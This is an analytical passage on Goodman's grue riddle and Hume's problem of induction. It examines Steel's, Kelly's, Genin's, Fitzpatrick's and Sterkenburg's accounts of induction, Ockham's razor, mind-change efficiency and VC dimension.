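Hume's argument, as Steel presents it, is a dilemma about the principle behind all inductive reasoning. If the principle were a truth of logic, denying it would be a contradiction, but it is not. If the principle is a matter of fact, only an inductive argument could support it, and that would be circular. Steel proposes that the principle may instead be a norm, and that a mathematical proof may show that following it serves the aim of finding the truth. Steel compares this to dividing $611 equally among thirteen people. We can show by arithmetic, without any experience of past divisions, that giving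 each person $47 achieves the aim.

His principle of induction has two clauses, which apply to each generalisation on the inquirer's list:

- there is some number n such that the inquirer conjectures the generalisation after at least n positive instances and no counterinstance
- the inquirer rejects the generalisation after a counterinstance

Steel proves that following this principle is necessary and sufficient for reliability in what he calls simple enumerative induction, where the only hypotheses are a generalisation and its negation. It is sufficient for the same reason that the natural rule is reliable. It is necessary because someone who breaks the first clause fails as the sceptic does, and someone who breaks the second can keep a generalisation after it has been refuted.

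The principle does not specify how large n should be, and it allows a different n for each hypothesis. In the infinitely iterated riddle, it therefore permits the million-emerald rule, which accepts "all grue(1,000,001)" immediately but requires 1,000,001 green emeralds before accepting "all green". So Steel's argument does not solve Goodman's riddle, even if it solves Hume's problem of induction.

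In his first objection, Howson takes a list containing "all green" and "all grue" and deletes "all green". The inquirer can still follow the principle, but if all emeralds are green, she will never find the truth. Howson concludes that following the principle is not sufficient for reliability. He also objects that Steel has no right to assume the true hypothesis is on the list. There are in general uncountably many possible data streams, and Howson considers it question-begging to stipulate that the list always contains the right description of the actual one.

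Steel answers that his theorem covers only simple enumerative induction. The list of hypotheses is part of what defines an inductive problem, so deleting one gives a different problem. Strictly by his definition, the deletion does not even make the rule unreliable, because a reliable rule has to succeed only on streams where some hypothesis on the list is true. This reply saves the theorem but does little to help an inquirer who sees an endless run of green emeralds.

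Steel also argues that the example supports his view. If a list may be incomplete, the inquirer should prefer a method that adds hypotheses as the data come in, and that method must also follow the principle of induction to be reliable. He treats "the true hypothesis is on the list" as a further hypothesis to which the principle applies.

Steel's main objection is that Howson confuses two problems. Hume asked what could justify an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Howson is worried about unconceived alternatives, the possibility that the true hypothesis is one nobody has thought of. Steel is right that these are different. "All emeralds are green" and its negation cover every possibility, yet the next emerald could still be blue, so Hume's problem arises even when no hypothesis is missing.

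For grue, however, Howson's point about uncountably many streams is serious. If every infinite sequence of green and blue is possible, no method can reliably identify the actual one. A method makes one conjecture for each finite sample, and there are only as many finite samples as whole numbers, so it can conjecture at most that many streams. There are more infinite sequences of two colours than whole numbers, so the method must fail on most of them. A reliable solution to a riddle of this form therefore requires excluding some streams beforehand. Schulte's list and the list of all streams with finitely many colour changes both do this, and both make the problem solvable, but only Schulte's favours green.

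Kaiser judges that Steel avoids Howson's second objection without answering it, because Howson denies the assumption that Steel builds into his definition of the problem. Kaiser takes a remedy from hypothesis testing in biology, where researchers set a null hypothesis against its negation. If a list of hypotheses always consists of a generalisation and its negation, logic alone guarantees that one of them is true. This repairs Steel's answer to Hume but does not help to choose between green and grue. "All emeralds are grue(3)" and its negation form as complete a list as "all emeralds are green" and its negation, and an inquirer who uses the grue list and wants to minimise mind changes will project grue after two green emeralds.

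## Does Kelly's account of Ockham's razor give a stronger reason to prefer "green"?

Many people first reply to Goodman that "all emeralds are green" is simpler than "all emeralds are grue", so Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence, favours green. But a grue speaker will say that "all grue" is simpler, and nobody has shown that the world is simple anyway. Kelly tries to deal with both difficulties in his later work. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005), he compares a fixed preference for simple theories to a thermometer with no mercury in it. The preference cannot indicate where the truth lies, because it favours "simple" however complex the truth is. He argues that it can still help us reach the truth more directly.

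Kelly compares an inquirer to a driver lost in a small town who asks a resident the way home. She sends every stranger to the same highway entrance without knowing where they live. If the driver ignores her, he ends up on a mountain track, turns round, and passes her again on the way to the highway. Her advice is good wherever he lives, because following it saves him the U-turn. The U-turn corresponds to a change of mind that the inquirer could have avoided.

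### The efficiency theorem

Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, proved such a theorem about "effects". An effect that is present can stay hidden for any length of time, but one that is absent will never appear. For example, detecting a slight bend in a curve may take very precise measurements. The inquirer sees which effects have appeared so far, knows that there will be only finitely many, and wants the complete list. The complexity of a possible world, given the evidence so far, is the number of effects still to come in it. The simplest answer is that no more will appear.

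Kelly judges a method by its false answers, its mind changes (which he calls retractions) and how late those changes come. One record is at least as good as another only if it is no worse in any of these respects, so he does not weigh them against each other. He then compares worst cases separately at each level of complexity (worlds with no further effects, worlds with one more, and so on). A method is efficient if, at every level, its worst case is at least as good as that of any reliable method that has given the same answers so far.

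The theorem states that three descriptions of a reliable method are equivalent from any point in the inquiry onwards:

- it gives the simplest answer or suspends judgement, and never drops the simplest answer while it remains simplest
- it is efficient
- no reliable alternative with the same past answers ever has a better worst case at every level that is still possible

To see why, suppose three effects have appeared and an inquirer already answers "four". The demon shows her no more effects until she goes back to "three", which she must eventually do if her method is reliable. He then produces a fourth effect, waits until she accepts "four", produces a fifth, and so on. Someone who had stayed with "three" would also change her mind once for each new effect, but she would avoid the initial change from "four" to "three".

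For the infinitely iterated riddle, we can treat the arrival of blue as the effect and compare the worst-case number of mind changes at each level.

| Streams | Natural rule | Rule that opens with "all grue(3)" |
|---|---|---|
| no blue emerald ever appears | 0 | 1 |
| blue appears at some time t | 1 | 2 |

The natural rule does better in both rows. Schulte's uniqueness result already favoured it, based on a single worst case for the whole problem. Kelly's levels also let us compare methods in problems where that worst case is infinite for every method.

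The million-emerald rule has a further disadvantage if we count when mind changes happen as well as how many there are. An inquirer who has followed it for ten emeralds may eventually have to give up "all grue(1,000,001)". Switching to "all green" requires one mind change whether it happens now or after 1,000,001 green emeralds, but the earlier switch is better. Past violations of Ockham's razor therefore don't justify further ones.

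In 2010 Kelly and Mayo-Wilson proved, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, that randomising does not help, so an inquirer gains nothing by tossing a coin between green and grue. This differs from games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a player who chooses at random has a better worst case than one who always makes the same choice. If a random method becomes ever more likely to give the true answer, the demon can still take it through the same sequence of mind changes with a probability as close to 1 as he likes.

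### Ranking the hypotheses

A grue speaker will want to know who decides what is simple. The June 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy computes a simplicity rank from the list of hypotheses alone. A hypothesis gets rank 0 if some finite sample can establish it by refuting all the others. We then remove the rank 0 hypotheses, give rank 1 to any that a finite sample can establish among those left, and repeat. A higher rank means a simpler hypothesis.

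In the infinitely iterated riddle, t−1 green emeralds followed by a blue one establish "all grue(t)", so every grue hypothesis gets rank 0. The only remaining hypothesis, "all green", gets rank 1. The entry's Ockham theorem connects these ranks with mind changes. When some finite number of mind changes is enough, an optimal method adopts a hypothesis only if it is the uniquely simplest one left, and changes its mind only when the evidence refutes that hypothesis.

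Kelly's numbering is the reverse, with 0 for the simplest. One sentence in section 5.4 of the encyclopedia entry also gives the lower rank to the simpler of two hypotheses. This conflicts with the entry's own definition, under which "all ravens are black" has rank 1 and the less simple "some raven is not black" has rank 0.

The ranks do not give a new reason to prefer green, because they depend on the list of hypotheses. On a list like Chart's, "all grue" gets rank 1 and "all green" gets 0. If there is a last critical time, every hypothesis gets 0. If any finite number of colour changes is possible and each stream is a separate hypothesis, no sample establishes any hypothesis, so the procedure assigns no ranks.

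Kelly calls his notion of simplicity "grue-proof". He contrasts it with theories that measure simplicity by the length of the shortest description. If a laboratory records green as 0 and blue as 1, such a theory favours an unbroken run of zeros. Recording grue and bleen instead changes which stream of observations the theory favours. Kelly's complexity depends only on which streams are possible and which answer is true on each, and recoding the data changes neither. This is the language invariance that Schulte claimed, and it has the same limit, since posing a different problem can still change which answer is preferred.

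### The same emeralds, a different question

For Kelly, simplicity depends on the question as well as on the possible streams. He remarks that any refutable law becomes the simplest answer when the alternative is its negation. He counts this as an advantage, because it explains why statisticians treat a precise hypothesis as the default. But if every stream is possible and the question is whether all emeralds are grue(3), "yes" is the simplest answer after two green emeralds.

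The wording of the question also matters for a weaker aim than minimising all mind changes. Konstantin Genin and Kelly ask only that a method avoid regressive mind changes, in which it drops a true hypothesis for a false one, because replacing one falsehood with another does not take an inquirer away from the truth. This is close to the stability that Lin requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this aim with Plato's remark that true opinions are of little value while they can still run away, and cites theories on which a true belief is knowledge only if no further truth would dislodge it.

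When each "all grue(t)" is a separate answer, this aim does not single out green. A rule can project any number of grue predicates in turn and, like the million-emerald rule, give up only false hypotheses. Genin and Kelly call one hypothesis simpler than another if all evidence that fits the first also fits the second. By that test, neither "all green" nor "all grue(t)" is simpler, because t green emeralds fit only "all green" and a blue emerald at t fits only "all grue(t)".

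Suppose the question is only "all green or not?", which has the same form as Lin's question about ravens. Every sample that fits "all green" also fits "not all green", so "all green" is simpler. The table shows the million-emerald rule applied to a stream whose first blue emerald is the 2,000,000th.

| Emeralds seen | Which hypothesis? | All green or not? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000,000 | all grue(1,000,001): false | not all green: true |
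| 1,000,001 to 1,999,999 | all green: false | all green: false |
| 2,000,000 onwards | all grue(2,000,000): true | not all green: true |

The rule makes the same conjectures about emeralds in both columns, but its first mind change is regressive only in the right-hand one. The demon can force a regressive mind change on any reliable method that answers "not all green" on a green sample, by showing it green emeralds until it accepts "all green" and then showing it a blue one. A reliable method that avoids regressive mind changes must therefore answer "all green" or suspend judgement on a green sample. Kelly and Genin's *Simplicity and Scientific Questions* uses "Will every outcome be green?" as an example, and states the general result that a reliable method whose answers never form a cycle satisfies Ockham's razor.

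This is a stronger reason to prefer green than the count of all mind changes, because it rests on an aim that is harder to reject. But it applies only to someone who groups all the grue hypotheses together as "not all green". An inquirer who wants to know which stream is actual has no reason to group them this way.

The verdict can also depend on the inquirer's question, even if the set of possible streams is symmetric between green and grue. Suppose that every stream with finitely many colour changes is possible, and that two green emeralds have appeared. One inquirer asks how many times the stream will change between green and blue. Another asks how many times it will change between grue and bleen, with critical time 3.

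| Question | Simplest answer | Third emerald |
|---|---|---|
| How many green-blue changes? | none | green |
| How many grue-bleen changes? | none | blue |

Both inquirers have the same evidence and allow the same streams. Kelly's theorem implies that both should expect no more changes than they have seen, but this leads them to opposite predictions.

If an inquirer wants to count both green-blue and grue-bleen changes, Ockham's razor favours neither colour for the third emerald, because a green one would add a grue-bleen change and a blue one would add a green-blue change. Kelly describes a similar case, in which a machine emits two kinds of particle and the inquirer can hear the next one rattling inside before seeing which kind it is. Guessing risks a mind change that waiting would avoid, so by Ockham's razor the inquirer should suspend judgement.

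### Worst cases and averages

An inquirer might care more about the average number of mind changes than about the worst case. Kelly worked out the consequences for a question such as "all green or not?". One possible rule answers "not all green" for the first i emeralds and switches to "all green" if none of them is blue. It changes its mind once if all emeralds are green, twice if the first blue one comes after i, and never if one of the first i is blue. The natural rule changes its mind once if a blue emerald ever appears.

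Suppose the probability that all emeralds are green is 0.4. The natural rule then has an expected 0.6 mind changes. Its rival has 0.4 plus twice the probability that the first blue emerald comes after i. A large enough i makes this second term as small as we like, so the rival then has fewer expected mind changes than the natural rule, and the later it switches to "all green", the fewer it has. If the probability of "all green" is above one half, the natural rule has fewer expected mind changes for every i.

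Kelly concludes that Bayesians must either favour the simple hypothesis from the start, which assumes what they set out to justify, or reject Ockham's razor. He therefore leaves probabilities out. He also rejects two more familiar standards. The first requires a method to do at least as well as every other in all possible worlds, and no method can, because a wild guess may turn out to be right at once. The second compares methods by their worst case over the whole problem, which can't distinguish between them when it is infinite for every method. Computer scientists have the same difficulty with the running times of algorithms, and they solve it by comparing worst cases among inputs of equal length. Kelly adopts this solution but uses complexity instead of length.

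This makes the standard less arbitrary than it first appears. But the comparison with computing is weaker for grue, because people usually agree on the length of an input, while someone who counts grue-bleen changes sorts the same streams into different levels from someone who counts green-blue changes.

### What to expect of the next emerald

Critics have also complained that avoiding mind changes is only a practical convenience and has no bearing on what we ought to believe. Kelly replies that epistemologists already value verifiability, and that a claim is verifiable if a method can start from "no" and reach the truth about it with at most one mind change. He argues that if one mind change matters to knowledge, then two or three matter as well.

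Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, accepts that efficiency may be a genuinely epistemic aim, but objects that a theory's efficiency gives us no warrant for relying on its predictions. After a run of green emeralds, the efficient conjecture implies that the next one will be green. But the efficiency theorem holds even if the next one is blue, so it gives no reason to expect green. Fitzpatrick gives the example of people who board an aircraft tomorrow. They trust standard aerodynamics and reject a grue-like variant on which aircraft start falling out of the sky tomorrow. Kelly holds that simplicity is the basis for choosing between such theories, so Fitzpatrick argues that a justification of simplicity ought to support the passengers' confidence.

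Kelly had already conceded that no non-circular argument can show that simplicity tracks the truth immediately. Fitzpatrick offers two replies on Kelly's behalf. The first is that nobody has answered Hume, so efficiency is the most we can hope for. Fitzpatrick agrees that no fully adequate theory of inductive support exists, but thinks that an account which leaves out all confidence in prediction has not solved the problem. He compares it to an answer to scepticism about the external world that gives us no grounds for believing we have hands. The second reply is that an inquirer could choose prior probabilities that make Bayesian updating converge efficiently, then use them as degrees of confidence. Fitzpatrick answers that these probabilities would be justified by how they help inquiry converge in the long run, which gives no reason to trust them about the next case.

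The two questions about colour changes support Fitzpatrick. If efficiency warranted predictions, then on the same evidence it would warrant one inquirer in predicting that the third emerald is green and the other in predicting that it is blue. Kelly's theorem is more plausible as advice on how to conduct an inquiry than as a reason to expect a particular colour.

### Help from statistical learning theory

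Statistical learning theory is directly about prediction. It studies how well a hypothesis chosen to fit a random sample will do on further cases from the same source. This depends on the capacity of the class of hypotheses we choose from, which the theory measures by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of cases for which the class contains a hypothesis to fit each possible pattern of labels.

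The class that contains only "all green" has dimension 0, because it cannot fit both colours for even one emerald. The class of all grue hypotheses can fit either colour for a single emerald, but it cannot make an earlier emerald blue and a later one green, so its dimension is 1. A preference for the class of lower dimension therefore gives the natural rule. Steel showed in 2009 that the two learning theories agree on a family of such problems, which he calls "strongly VC ordered".

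Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, uses this theory to defend a qualified argument for simplicity. Capacity is a property of classes of hypotheses, not of single hypotheses. A class containing only "All grue(3)" also has dimension 0, so the preference for green depends on which hypothesis we set apart from the rest. The theory also guarantees only that we'll probably find a hypothesis close to the best one in the class, and the best one may still be bad. Sterkenburg concludes that we have reason to express our background assumptions as a simple class if we can, and that prior knowledge has to supply those assumptions.

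The theory also assumes that all cases, observed and unobserved, are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Emeralds examined before t are not a random sample of all examined emeralds, because the sample could not have included any examined after t. To apply the guarantee to those later emeralds, we would have to assume that the time of examination makes no difference to colour, which is what someone who takes grue seriously doubts.
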